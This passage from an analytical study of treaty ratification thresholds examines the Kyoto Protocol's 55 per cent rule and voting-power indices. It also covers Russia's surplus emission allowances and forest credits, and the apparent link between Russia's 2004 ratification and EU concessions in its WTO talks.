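After the United States withdrew in 2001, Japan was almost able to block the protocol alone. It needed only a partner with more than about 0.35 per cent of emissions, such as Denmark, which had 0.38 per cent. Once Australia also declined to ratify, Japan and Germany could each have blocked the protocol alone, but Germany belonged to the European Union, which was trying to bring it into force.

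*Forging a More Effective Global Climate Treaty* (Stavins 2004) did the same arithmetic. With the United States and Australia out, the ratifiers would have accounted for about 44 per cent without Russia and less than 53 per cent without Japan. The official list gives 53.2 per cent without Japan, still below the threshold.

Published shares differ because the official list is a legal record, fixed when states adopted the protocol. It covers only the 34 Annex I parties that had submitted their first national reports by 11 December 1997, and excludes emissions and removals from land use and forestry. Ukraine is not on the list, but India Environment Portal's *The numbers game* (2001) described the country, with roughly 2.5 per cent of emissions, as unexpected help in reaching the threshold without the United States.

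Le Tensorer and Merlin used a UNFCCC database that includes Ukraine, at 4.93 per cent, as well as Lithuania, Croatia and Slovenia. Their emissions figures for the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Switzerland are about a tenth of the official ones, which looks like an error in the data. These differences don't affect the finding that the United States had far more power than any other state, and Russia is indispensable after the American withdrawal on either set of figures. Japan's position depends on which figures are used. On Le Tensorer and Merlin's, the margin after the American and Australian refusals would be 8.03 points and Japan's share 7.84, so Japan would not have been indispensable.

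### What a higher threshold does

Le Tensorer and Merlin also calculated voting power under a hypothetical successor to Kyoto that would count all countries' 1995 emissions. Raising its threshold narrows the power gap between the two largest emitters and makes each better able to block the treaty.

| Threshold | United States: share of power | United States: power to prevent action | China: share of power | China: power to prevent action |
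|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 22.68% | 0.90 | 13.68% | 0.54 |
| 60% | 22.26% | 0.97 | 17.66% | 0.77 |
| 65% | 17.34% | 0.998 | 16.36% | 0.94 |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a more extreme case. Its Board of Governors usually decides by a majority of weighted votes but needs 85 per cent for some important decisions. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, found that the United States, with 16.49 per cent of the votes, has a normalised Banzhaf index of 23.26 per cent at the 50 per cent threshold and 2.90 per cent at the 85 per cent threshold. Japan, China and Germany have the same index as the United States at 85 per cent, although none has more than 6.14 per cent of the votes.

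At the 85 per cent threshold, the United States is the only member that can block a decision alone, because it holds more than 15 per cent of the votes. Its leverage to block is therefore greater at this threshold, even though its measured voting power falls from 23.26 to 2.90 per cent.

Comparing normalised figures across different rules is a mistake because they show how members share the total, and the total itself changes with the rule. Felsenthal and Machover give an example with four members, one vote each and three votes needed. If the fourth member loses its vote, each remaining member's share of power rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but its probability of being pivotal falls from 3/8 to 1/4, because all three must now agree.

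Higher thresholds also make any decision less likely. Petróczy recommends a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent for the IMF, because power would then match voting weights most closely. At 58 per cent, 26.16 per cent of possible coalitions could pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority.

A named-state requirement is the extreme case. The test-ban treaty enters into force only if all 44 Annex 2 states ratify it, so every one of them is pivotal in the only combination of decisions that succeeds. Each therefore has 1/44 of the power, or about 2.3 per cent, on both the normalised Banzhaf and the Shapley–Shubik index, whether it is the United States or a country with a single research reactor. Each state's power to prevent action is 1, and its power to initiate action is almost zero. If each state decided by tossing a coin, the probability of entry into force would be 1 in 2⁴⁴,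 or about 1 in 17.6 trillion.

### Why the indices missed Russia

Nobody would have identified Russia as the state to worry about from a Banzhaf table for the original protocol, and contemporary observers did not either. About two years after the protocol's adoption, a paper from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, linked concern about the high threshold to the European Union's wait for the United States.

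The coin-toss assumption is largely responsible, because it gives every combination of decisions the same probability. Many of these combinations are very unlikely in practice, such as Germany refusing while Russia, the United States and half of the other European states ratify. The coalition that brought Kyoto into force contained nearly every Annex I party except the United States and Australia. With coin-toss decisions and the official shares, only about 1% of the coalitions that reach the threshold exclude the United States.

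Penrose defended the assumption by arguing that future decisions are hard to predict. It is reasonable for judging whether a voting rule is fair over many unknown issues. But states deciding whether to ratify a treaty face one issue, and governments' views on it are partly known. Napel accepts that this kind of index may be of little help in predicting a particular vote, because interests, alliances and bargaining skill can matter more than the voting rule. Coleman likewise offered the analysis as an input to predictions of behaviour rather than a basis for them.

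Removing the states that have refused improves the measure but is not enough by itself, because it leaves Russia and Japan with practically equal scores in the Kyoto case. Once the United States is excluded, Russia's power to prevent action rises from about 0.17 to exactly 1, and Japan's rises above 0.9999. If Japan also stays out, the other parties can spare only about 0.34 per cent of emissions. Eleven parties are small enough to be missing, and only 100 coalitions still reach the threshold, compared with millions that include Japan.

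But one of those 100 coalitions, in which everyone except the United States and Japan ratifies, was a realistic prospect. A useful index therefore has to account for likely ratifiers as well as known refusals. If the United States has refused, Russia and Japan are undecided, and all other Annex I parties are certain to ratify, Russia has 100 per cent of the power and Japan has none. The treaty enters into force if Russia ratifies, because the total is 55.3 per cent even without Japan, and it fails if Russia refuses, whatever Japan does.

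If Australia then refuses, the treaty needs both Russia and Japan, and each has 50 per cent. Australia's refusal gives Japan a veto, and Russia has to share its position with a second holdout. *Dismantling of a breakthrough* (Böhringer and Vogt, 2002) similarly found that the remaining parties outside the European Union gained veto power after the American withdrawal and used it to win concessions.

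Some indices also take account of relationships between voters. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) adds known alliances to one index. Petróczy reviews work by Aleskerov and colleagues that includes countries' preferences about coalition partners. On their measure, the group of countries that the Netherlands represents on the IMF's Executive Board is more powerful than the United States when decisions need 85 per cent of the votes.

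Such refinements need estimates of what governments want, and a small error in those estimates can change how decisive a state appears. Similarly, Australia's decision changed the result for Japan, although Australia accounted for only 2.1 per cent of emissions.

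## Surplus emission allowances as a payment written into Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol gave Russia a valuable surplus of emission allowances before anyone needed Russia's ratification. It let Russia emit as much per year in 2008–2012 as it had in 1990, although the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut its emissions far below that level. Russia could sell the unused allowances to countries that were short of them if it ratified the protocol and the protocol entered into force. The surplus therefore worked like a side payment built into the treaty, whether or not the negotiators intended it as one.

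### How a 1990 baseline produced a surplus

Each industrialised country with a Kyoto target received emission allowances for 2008 to 2012. According to Carbon Market Watch (2012), a campaign group, each allowance let a country emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. Article 17 of the protocol let countries with spare allowances sell them to countries that exceeded their targets.

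A country's stock of allowances was its base-year emissions multiplied by its target and then by five. The target was 92 per cent of 1990 emissions for the European Union, 94 per cent for Japan, and 100 per cent for Russia and Ukraine. Henry and Sundstrom (2007) note in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* that Russia and Ukraine insisted on the 1990 level even though their emissions had dropped substantially.

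Grubb's *The Kyoto-Marrakech System* shows Russia's industrial carbon dioxide emissions falling from 647 million tonnes of carbon in 1990 to 451 million in 2000. If emissions had stayed at their 2000 levels, Russia would have had about 196 million tonnes of carbon to spare each year, and Ukraine another 87 million. Russia's surplus equals roughly 720 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of carbon.

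Critics called the surplus "hot air" because a country could sell it without reducing its emissions. Its size depended on how fast the Russian and Ukrainian economies recovered. Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, compared six scenarios. With rapid growth based on coal, Russia would have a surplus of only 9 million tonnes of carbon over the five years. In the central scenario, Russia would have 877 million tonnes and Ukraine 241 million.

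At prices of $20 to $150 per tonne of carbon, the central estimate of the surplus was worth $4 billion to $34 billion a year to Russia and Ukraine together. By comparison, Russia earned about $10 billion from natural gas exports in 1997. Victor and colleagues doubted that governments would ratify a protocol that gave the two countries such a windfall.

### Better terms at Bonn and Marrakesh

The 1997 text left the rules on trading and forests unfinished. At The Hague in November 2000, the European Union wanted to limit how much of its target a country could meet through trading and projects abroad, which would have reduced demand for surplus allowances. The talks failed, and when they resumed in Bonn in July 2001, after the United States had withdrawn its support, the Union gave up the limit, according to *The climate regime from The Hague to Marrakech* (Dessai 2001).

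The Bonn deal also let countries earn extra allowances for carbon absorbed by managed forests, up to a national cap. Russia's cap was 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. Dessai reports that the day after ministers reached the deal, Russia held up the talks for a day to demand that its cap be doubled.

The issue passed to the next conference, in Marrakesh. On 9 November 2001, the conference president proposed 25 million tonnes for Russia in a draft decision, UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001). The next day, governments agreed on 33 million. UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001) lists 17.63 million for Russia, with a footnote changing it to 33.00 million.

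Officially, the increase corrected an error, according to footnotes about the 25 million in the president's draft and the 33 million in the French text of the final decision, UNFCCC's *Activités de gestion des forêts au titre du paragraphe 4 de l’article* (2001). Two different corrections in two days look more like bargaining. Scientific estimates also varied too widely to settle the number. Victor and colleagues cite estimates for Russia's forests around the early 1990s that range from a net absorption of 184 million tonnes of carbon a year to a net release of 69 million.

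Japan and Canada also received large forest caps. The table compares them with 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, using Grubb's emissions data.

| Party | Forest cap (million tonnes of carbon a year) | Cap as a share of 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 33.00 | 5.1% |
| Japan | 13.00 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 12.00 | 9.3% |
| European Union (15 members) | 5.17 | 0.6% |

The Union, which was trying to save the protocol, received the least in both columns. Its members had less forest than Russia or Canada, but forest area does not explain why Japan's cap was higher than Canada's. The negotiators discounted forest absorption by 85 per cent to exclude growth that people had not caused, but they also considered how much effort each country needed to meet its target. Japan's cap covered well over half of the 6 per cent cut the country had accepted.

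Japan also won a delay, as governments agreed to wait until the protocol was in force before deciding whether to make the penalties for missing a target legally binding. Russia benefited from softer reporting rules in the Marrakesh terms, which let a country trade allowances even if its forest data fell short of the required quality. Dessai explains that Russia apparently could not meet the forest reporting requirements and would have been unable to sell its surplus without these rules.

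McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, estimated the effect of these changes in tonnes. The average target loosened from 96.6 per cent of 1990 emissions after Kyoto to 101 per cent after Marrakesh, and Russia's rose to 105 per cent. In their statistical model, Russia's predicted surplus for 2010 grew from about 520 million to 615 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average country with a target had a predicted shortfall, which shrank from 22.9 million to 9.7 million tonnes.

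### More leverage, fewer buyers

The American withdrawal made Russia indispensable to the protocol, but it also removed the largest potential buyer of Russia's allowances. In 2000, American emissions were about 300 million tonnes of carbon above the country's Kyoto target, according to Grubb. The European Union was about 70 million tonnes above its target and Canada about 40 million. Russia and Ukraine could have supplied more than twice what the Union and Canada needed. They also faced competition from the ten countries about to join the Union, which had a combined surplus of more than 80 million tonnes.

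Grubb collected studies of how the US withdrawal would affect the price of allowances. In the four that gave prices both with and without the United States, the price fell by 55 to 84 per cent. In a fifth, it fell to nearly zero.

Estimates of Russia's yearly income from selling allowances fell even further, by about 95 per cent at both ends of the range. Henry and Sundstrom report estimates of $4 billion to $35 billion in 2001, and $150 million to $2 billion in a 2004 study by Cambridge Economic Policy Associates, a consultancy.

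The American withdrawal explains only part of the drop. The earlier range comes from Victor and colleagues and includes Ukraine; for Russia alone, their central scenario implies about $3.5 billion to $26 billion a year. Forecasts of Russian emissions had also fallen since that estimate, and the forest credits had added to the supply of allowances.

Low demand made the extra forest credits less valuable too. In one model that Grubb describes, the former communist countries would have earned the most, slightly over $2 billion a year, by selling only a fifth of their surplus. Selling more would have lowered the price too much. A seller holding back four-fifths of its surplus earns almost nothing from additional allowances. The forest credits were useful mainly as insurance against fast economic growth, or as savings for a later period.

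The low price of allowances may have strengthened Russia's position by making a refusal to ratify more believable, since Russia would lose less income from its surplus by refusing. As in the game models, a smaller gain from the treaty also justified asking for more in return for ratifying. Russia therefore had reason to look for compensation outside the climate talks, and the 2004 trade deal provided some.

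### Deliberate payment or accident of the baseline

Russia and Ukraine pressed for emission targets at their 1990 levels, and the other governments agreed, although both countries' emissions were already well below those levels. A baseline from the mid-1990s would have removed most of the surplus but left the two countries with little to gain from joining. According to Grubb, the promise of international payments held together the political consensus behind Kyoto. On this reading, the other governments accepted the surplus to secure the two countries' participation.

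But the 1990 baseline was not chosen to suit Russia, since governments had already used it in the 1992 climate convention, when industrialised countries agreed to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Grubb notes that many economists expected emissions in the former communist countries to rebound sharply, so negotiators in 1997 may not have realised how large a surplus they were granting. Other former communist countries also received surpluses. McLean and Stone calculate that Poland's target, a 6 per cent cut from an earlier base year, allowed it to emit 15.5 per cent more than in 1990.

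The original surplus is also unlikely to have been a payment for a decisive ratification, because Russia's ratification was not yet indispensable in 1997. Victor and colleagues estimated the surplus in *The Kyoto Protocol Carbon Bubble* (1998), more than two years before the American withdrawal.

McLean and Stone's model supports the same conclusion. After they accounted for characteristics such as population, land area and a communist past, Russia's surplus was about 368 million tonnes of carbon dioxide larger than expected under the 1997 terms, and 394 million larger under the Marrakesh terms. Most of Russia's unusual advantage therefore predates its veto. But the measure cannot distinguish hard bargaining from an unusually deep industrial collapse, because either would produce a large surplus.

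The additional forest credit is much easier to interpret as a payment. Russia demanded it after the American withdrawal, and the other governments nearly doubled the cap within four months. But they attached no deadline for ratification, so Russia could claim the credit whenever it joined and had no reason to hurry. It took another three years to ratify. McLean and Stone also did not find that countries with looser targets ratified sooner.

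### What became of the surplus

Western governments were reluctant to pay Russia for reductions that had already happened. Russian officials therefore proposed a green investment scheme, under which Russia would spend the proceeds of allowance sales on environmental projects. Grubb expected the idea to appeal to Japan and Canada, where campaigners objected to buying allowances with no conditions attached.

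Russia sold few of its allowances. It still had almost 7 billion when governments met in Doha in late 2012, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Bursting Kyoto’s Hot Air Bubble (COP18 analysis)*. That is more than twice the five-year surplus of about 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the central scenario of Victor and colleagues. Part of the difference is because the allowances covered six gases, while the scenario covered only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

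Russia made more use of joint implementation, a Kyoto mechanism that gave credits to projects that reduced emissions in countries with targets. In June 2005, for example, Denmark agreed to invest €20 million in two Russian power plants in return for credits. The host country had to cancel one allowance for every credit it issued. This would normally discourage a government from approving projects that didn't reduce emissions, because it would have to make up for the cancelled allowances with cuts elsewhere, but a country with billions of spare allowances could approve such projects without making those cuts.

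Russia and Ukraine issued more than 90 per cent of Joint Implementation credits, according to Carbon Market Watch's *New study adds pressure on UN climate talks to address hot air* (2015). Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) concluded in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that about three-quarters of the credits probably did not represent additional reductions. Their policy brief of the same title puts the total issued by March 2015 at almost 872 million. Climate Home News reported in *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* that some Russian chemical plants increased their production of two potent greenhouse gases, HFC-23 and SF6, to earn credits for destroying them.

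At Doha, governments had to decide what to do with about 13 billion unused allowances, including roughly 3 billion held by Ukraine and 800 million by Poland. If countries had used them all, they could have avoided further climate action until 2026, according to an analysis that Carbon Market Watch cites. The governments agreed on several limits for Kyoto's second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020:

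- Only countries that accepted a new target could use their old surplus, and only to meet their own target.
- Each of these countries could buy surplus allowances from others, up to 2 per cent of its own first-period stock.
- New targets generally could not exceed a country's average emissions in 2008–2010, which prevented a new surplus.

The European Union, Japan, Australia, Norway and three smaller countries also promised not to buy surplus allowances. Russia had refused to take a second target, so it could not use its own surplus, and it had almost no one to sell it to.

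Russia objected to the Doha package, but the chair declared a consensus anyway. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine blocked one strand of the climate talks in Bonn and demanded clearer rules for making decisions, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Challenges Consensus Rule at Heart of UN Climate Talks*. Their protest delayed that strand by two weeks but did not restore the value of the allowances.

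Russia nearly doubled its forest credit in 2001 by holding up negotiations, but by 2012 the protocol no longer needed its ratification. Victor and colleagues had warned that governments would take away any unused surplus, and had therefore expected Russia and Ukraine to sell theirs early. They also expected the two countries to leave the protocol once the income stopped.

### What the payment cost the climate

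Most of Russia's surplus allowances were never used, so they did not directly add to emissions. The extra forest credit, worth about 280 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over five years, made little difference to Russia because the country ended the period with billions of surplus allowances.

Joint implementation did more damage. Kollmuss and colleagues estimated that its credits may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes, a little under a fifth of the European Union's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, because buyers used them in place of real cuts. Companies in the Union's carbon market used almost two-thirds of the credits, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. The Union tightened its rules in 2013, too late to keep out hundreds of millions of credits.

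The potential harm was much larger. According to *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol*, after the American withdrawal the remaining countries could have met their combined target by trading surplus allowances, with no benefit to the climate. Buyers' reluctance and the Doha limits prevented most of this trading.

A tighter target for Russia would have avoided much of the actual damage too, because Russia would have had to offset each worthless credit with a real reduction. But it would also have given Russia less reason to ratify.

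## Russia's ratification of Kyoto and what it received

Russia's government promised in 2002 to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, but parliament did not vote until October 2004. In the meantime, Russian officials contradicted one another about ratification, and the European Union settled its main trade dispute with Russia largely on Russian terms. Many observers concluded that Russia had traded its ratification for help in joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). Neither side acknowledged a formal bargain, and both had other reasons for what they did.

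### From promise to ratification

Henry and Sundstrom recount that Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov told his cabinet in April 2002 that Russia should ratify, and announced at the Johannesburg summit that September that it would. A year later, Putin hosted a world climate conference in Moscow. According to Enviweb's *Putin Undecided on Kyoto, Snubs UN Appeals*, Kofi Annan and the French president, Jacques Chirac, sent messages supporting the protocol. Putin said that noble ideas should count for more than quick economic benefit and joked that a warmer Russia would spend less on fur coats, but did not commit to ratifying.

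The parliamentary election of December 2003 may have caused part of the delay. The Jamestown Foundation considered it risky for Putin to send Kyoto to the Duma before the election, because nationalists and deputies close to oil and metals companies opposed the treaty. The risk disappeared when United Russia, the party that supported Putin, won.

Russia was negotiating entry to the WTO at the same time, and in October 2003 the European Union set six conditions for it, all about opening Russia's energy market. In January 2004 Günter Verheugen, the European commissioner for enlargement, told a German parliamentary hearing that one could see WTO entry and Kyoto as "a political package". He thought Russia was trying to soften the Union's trade demands in return for Kyoto, according to Deutsche Welle's *Fresh Bid to Secure Russian Signature to Kyoto* (2004). A week later the campaign group Friends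 of the Earth asked Pascal Lamy, the trade commissioner, to call for a freeze on the WTO talks until Russia ratified, Agence Europe (2004) reported.

Before the EU–Russia summit of 21 May 2004, Russia warned that the leaders would not discuss Kyoto, according to AFP. At the summit, Lamy and the Russian economy minister, German Gref, signed a trade protocol, and Putin promised to speed up ratification of Kyoto. McLean and Stone report that the Duma approved the Kyoto Protocol that October by 334 votes to 73, and that the upper house followed within five days. The treaty entered into force the following February.

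### What the trade protocol contained

The WTO admits members by consensus, and any existing member can insist on a bilateral agreement with the applicant first. By signing its bilateral protocol with Russia, the European Union agreed to stop holding up Russia's application, but other members could still block it.

Gas pricing was the hardest issue. The Russian government kept the domestic price far below what Gazprom, the state-dominated gas company, charged abroad. The EU regarded this as an unfair subsidy to Russian exporters, such as metals and chemicals producers, and demanded that Russia raise domestic prices to world levels.

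Russia promised much less. According to the European Commission's statement on the deal, which a Dutch parliamentary website carried as *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), the gas price for industrial users would rise from $27–28 per thousand cubic metres to $37–42 by 2006 and $49–57 by 2010. Households were exempt. Western European countries were then paying $110 for Russian gas, so even in 2010 Russian industry would pay only about half that.

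Russia also kept Gazprom's export monopoly, though it offered independent firms access to the pipelines. The Economist (2004) called the gas terms a big win for Russia and reported that the country had until 2007 to open its telecoms market and until 2013 to reform the fees foreign airlines paid to fly over Siberia. Agence Europe's *Lamy regrets Russia's refusal to open up its banking and insurance market* (2004) reported that Lamy admitted within days that the Union had not obtained what it wanted. European banks and insurers still could not open branches freely in Russia.

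In return, Russia capped its average tariffs at 7.6 per cent for industrial goods, 11 per cent for fish and 13 per cent for farm products, and made commitments on services from transport to tourism. On Kyoto, Putin promised only that ratification would move faster, and gave no date. The EU had made its concession first and had to trust Russia to ratify. It kept some leverage because the WTO still had to approve the final terms of Russia's entry by consensus.

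### How much the gas concession was worth

Whether the Union gave up a lot depends on which of its demands was the real one.

| Gas price | Dollars per thousand cubic metres |
|---|---|
| Russian industry, 2004 | 27–28 |
| Estimated long-run cost of production, 2004 | 34–35 |
| Russia's promise for 2006 | 37–42 |
| Russia's promise for 2010 | 49–57 |
| Russian domestic price, 2007 | 64–72 |
| Russian industry, forecast for 2012 | 107 |
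| Western European price for Russian gas, 2004 | 110 |

The concession was large compared with the Union's demand for world prices. Tarr's *The Crucial Role for Competition in the Russian Gas Market* reports that Putin had declared Russia would not join the WTO if it had to charge the same price for gas at home and abroad. Tarr, a former World Bank economist, and a colleague had estimated that charging separate prices was worth about 2 per cent of Russia's GDP a year. That figure is a poor measure of what Russia gained from the concession, because it measures what Gazprom would lose by selling gas in Europe at cost. The Union wanted Russia to raise the domestic price instead, which would have hurt Russian industry without wiping out Gazprom's export profits.

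The Union also had a more modest demand, which Arancha Gonzalez, Lamy's spokeswoman at the European Commission, described as a price that would cover production costs and a minimum profit. *The Potential Impact on Europe of Russia's Evolving Domestic Gas Market* (Henderson, 2012) cites an estimate of $34–35 for the long-run cost of production. The price promised for 2006 was already above that estimate.

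The promise to raise domestic gas prices also required little that Russia was not already doing. Henderson describes increases of 20–25 per cent in the regulated price over 2000–2004. The government wanted to reduce Gazprom's losses on domestic sales, encourage energy efficiency and meet the requirements for WTO entry. The Commission noted that the agreed prices were consistent with Russia's own energy strategy. In 2006 Putin even endorsed the goal of making gas as profitable to sell at home as abroad, which was close to what he had refused to promise the Union. By 2007, according to Tarr's figures, the domestic price had passed the level promised for 2010. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Gazprom expected industrial users to pay an average of $107 in 2012.

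The original demand also had a weak legal basis. Ripinsky (2004), in *The system of gas dual pricing in Russia*, concluded that WTO rules gave other members no grounds for action against the low domestic price. The Union may therefore have conceded partly because it expected to lose the argument regardless of Kyoto.

### Eight years to membership

In April 2004, Commission president Romano Prodi thought Russia could realistically join the WTO by the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *Mr Prodi forecasts Russian membership of WTO by end of year* (2004). After the deal, Lamy considered entry unlikely before 2006. Russia became the 156th member in August 2012, 19 years after negotiations began, according to JURIST's *World Trade Organization admits Russia* (2012).

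To join the World Trade Organization, Russia had to reach bilateral agreements with 57 members, according to WTO Center's *W.T.O. Grants Russia Membership*. The European Union's consent was indispensable but not pivotal in 2004, because the United States, China and others had yet to agree. Russia's ratification of Kyoto was both indispensable and pivotal, so the Union soon had its treaty in force, while Russia had only one of the many consents it needed. If Russia discounted the future at 10 per cent a year, trade benefits that arrived eight years later were worth less than half as much as they would have been in 2004.

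Russia caused some of the delay in its WTO accession. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Accession to the WTO*, the country lowered meat import quotas and raised car tariffs, breaching commitments it had made during the talks, and Putin suggested in August 2008 that membership might not benefit Russia. The European Union and the United States were also still raising concerns about Russia's cheap domestic energy. In the final terms, Russia said it intended to develop market-based gas prices for industry and would keep regulating household prices, The Moscow Times reported.

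### Evidence that Russia traded its ratification

Six weeks before the May summit, Anders Åslund, an economist at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed almost the whole exchange in *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe* (Åslund 2004). He recommended that Russia commit itself to ratification and higher gas prices in return for the Union's agreement on the WTO, and named the summit as a suitable deadline. He suggested raising gas prices by about 20 per cent a year for five or six years, to roughly $67–84. The deal required only about 10 to 13 per cent a year, so Russia did better than he expected. His article was as much a recommendation as a forecast, and it is evidence only that an informed outsider could see that such a deal was possible.

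Sergei Yastrzhembsky, Putin's envoy to the Union, came close to stating the link in public. In the week of the summit, he said ratification would depend on whether Russia's interests were satisfied in other areas, and gave the WTO as an example. Putin denied a link but gave the Union credit for its concession.

Henry and Sundstrom also interviewed 14 people in Moscow and Washington. Alexander Golub, an economist at the American campaign group Environmental Defense, gave them the most specific account. He said that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the Commission that Russia might ratify if the Union dropped its demand for world-level gas prices. If he was right, the Commission knew that its concession might lead Russia to ratify. But Golub was describing his own employer's part in a success, and Henry and Sundstrom cite no confirmation from the Commission. They name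 campaigners, ministry officials, a Duma deputy and a business lobbyist among their interviewees, but nobody from Putin's staff or the Union's negotiating team.

European officials told The Economist that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. This could be literally true if intermediaries carried the message. The Commission also had reason not to admit a trade. European fertiliser makers were counting on the Commission to get Russian gas prices raised, and if it had admitted a trade, they would have learned that it had given up their complaint in exchange for a climate treaty.

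A tacit exchange is the most likely explanation for the timing of the two announcements, but it is harder to know whether Russia would have ratified without it. Valerii Bogomolov, a senior United Russia deputy, told McLean and Stone that Putin privately expected Russia to ratify eventually, but "neither soon, nor quickly". The Jamestown Foundation likewise thought that Putin had won concessions for a treaty he favoured anyway. On this account, the Union's concessions mainly made ratification happen sooner. However, Bogomolov's report is second-hand, and he gave it in June 2004, a month after the trade deal.

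### Other explanations

Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that Kyoto would choke Russia's growth. In August 2004 his institute calculated that Russia could stay within its 1990 emissions until 2012 only if its economy grew by no more than 1.25 per cent a year. Putin wanted to double GDP in a decade, which requires growth of about 7 per cent a year.

Critics replied that Illarionov had ignored that Russia was emitting less and less carbon per unit of output. Economists at Environmental Defense estimated that even if GDP doubled by 2012, emissions would reach only 86 per cent of the permitted level, and World Bank economists also doubted his model. The critics proved right, since Russia had a large stock of unused allowances in 2012, but this does not show what Putin believed in 2003.

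Real doubts about growth could explain Russia's hesitation in 2003, but they do not explain its decision to ratify in 2004 well. Putin promised to speed up ratification within days of a Russian Academy of Sciences report that said the protocol had no scientific foundation. Illarionov's institute published its most pessimistic estimate two months before the Duma vote. Aleksei Kokorin of the World Wildlife Fund suggested, more charitably, that Putin moved slowly because he wanted to be sure the critics were wrong.

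Concern for Russia's image in Europe probably mattered too. Shortly before Russia ratified, Gref described ratification as mainly a symbolic gesture to improve the country's standing. Campaigners encouraged this concern by asking European leaders to raise Kyoto with Putin personally. But as Henry and Sundstrom point out, concern for image cannot explain the two-year wait, because ratifying in 2002 would have helped Russia's image at least as much. It may help explain why Putin kept his promise after the Union had already signed the trade protocol.

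Rivalry between ministries slowed Russia's early work on Kyoto. The economic ministry became less supportive of the treaty in 2002, when it realised that the energy ministry might run the projects and emissions trading. A former energy official told Henry and Sundstrom that opinion in the energy ministry had also turned against ratification just before Putin decided in favour. If so, Putin overrode the ministry that had been the treaty's steadiest supporter. The economic ministry had more to gain from exchanging ratification for concessions in the WTO talks, since its minister, Gref, was also responsible for those talks.

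Russia's relations with Washington support the same conclusion as the trade deal. Natalia Olefirenko of Greenpeace Russia noticed that Putin began to back away from Kyoto after meeting President Bush in 2003, and thought he did not want to damage relations with the United States. Åslund thought Russia was choosing whether to do the Americans or the Europeans a favour, and that the Americans had little to offer in return. Putin went ahead with ratification even though Russia still needed American consent to join the WTO, so he cannot have expected Washington to punish him severely.

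### Why the decision rested with Putin

In a two-level game, leaders bargain abroad but need approval at home, so a leader can gain by pointing to a parliament that might refuse. Putin did so in May 2004, but by then United Russia controlled the Duma, and bills he endorsed passed quickly. The constitution also barred him from a third term, so he had little to fear from voters.

Most voters had no view on the protocol. Greenpeace arranged a survey of 1,000 Russians in 2003, mostly outside the big cities, and 81 per cent had never heard of it. Once Putin announced his decision, ministries that had disagreed for two years became almost unanimous. Buchner and Dall'Olio (2004) set out in *Russia* to explain the delay through domestic forces but still confirmed the president's key role.

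Domestic opposition helped Putin mainly by signalling that Russia might refuse to ratify. Illarionov compared Kyoto to the gulag and to Auschwitz in the international press while working as Putin's adviser, and many people assumed that he spoke for the president. Foreign governments could not be sure, so they had to take the possibility of a refusal seriously. In the game models, a state that would lose little by ratifying can win larger concessions by acting like one that would lose a lot, and Illarionov's campaign had that effect whether or not Putin intended it. Putin could overrule his adviser whenever he liked, so governments less eager for Russia's ratification might have ignored the campaign.

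McLean and Stone compared Russia with Poland, which had a far more independent parliament but ratified in December 2002 without receiving anything comparable. Poland was applying to join the European Union, which required applicants to ratify the environmental treaties it had joined. The European Commission later made Poland cut its planned emission allowances for 2005–2007 by 16.5 per cent. Poland's lively domestic politics gave it little leverage because its need for the Union was greater than the Union's need for its ratification. McLean and Stone also found no sign across countries that those likely to ratify slowly had received looser targets.

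The Russian case shows that a decisive ratification can win a concession on an unrelated matter. It does not show how large a concession such a ratification usually requires, since nobody can observe what Russia would have done if the Union had held firm on gas. The circumstances were also unusually favourable to a deal. Ratification placed almost no burden on Russia, the president could deliver it alone, and the Union happened to control something he wanted. A president facing a hostile parliament could have asked for the same concession but could not have promised ratification with the same confidence.

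### Slow implementation

Russia did little to implement the treaty at first. Its February 2005 plan often assigned the same task to several ministries and, according to one Russian specialist, contained only measures that predated ratification. The government did not decide whether emission credits belonged to the state, the regions or companies. In early 2007, Russia became the last Annex I party to submit its first full emissions inventory.

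These delays cost Russia money. Until it met the reporting rules, it could not approve joint implementation projects through its own agencies and had to send them to a United Nations committee. Japanese officials said they would rather buy allowances from Ukraine, which had better accounts. A government that had ratified for the income would probably have prepared to collect it, so the neglect supports the view that Putin ratified for reasons outside the climate regime.

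Henry and Sundstrom attribute Russia's slow implementation of Kyoto to the way it decided to ratify. Putin had not needed the agreement of the ministries and companies that would have to carry out the treaty, and years of mixed signals had given officials little reason to prepare. Other observers blamed a lack of resources, laziness or incompetence, which would have slowed implementation regardless of how Russia made its decision. Progress sped up sharply in late 2006 and 2007.

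Russia's slow implementation mattered less to the Union than it would have under most treaties, because Russia could meet its target without cutting emissions and the Union had chiefly needed its ratification to bring Kyoto into force for everyone else. The trade protocol rewarded Russia for joining Kyoto, but none of the reward depended on what Russia did afterwards. A similar deal would face a harder test under a treaty that required real effort from the reluctant state.

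## The test-ban treaty and its 44 required states

Russia gave up little by ratifying Kyoto, whereas the states whose ratification matters most to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would give up the right to test nuclear weapons. Each of the nine Annex 2 states that have not ratified can keep the treaty from entering into force, yet in thirty years none has traded its ratification for a concession comparable to the one Russia won on gas prices.

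### Eight targets and 44 names

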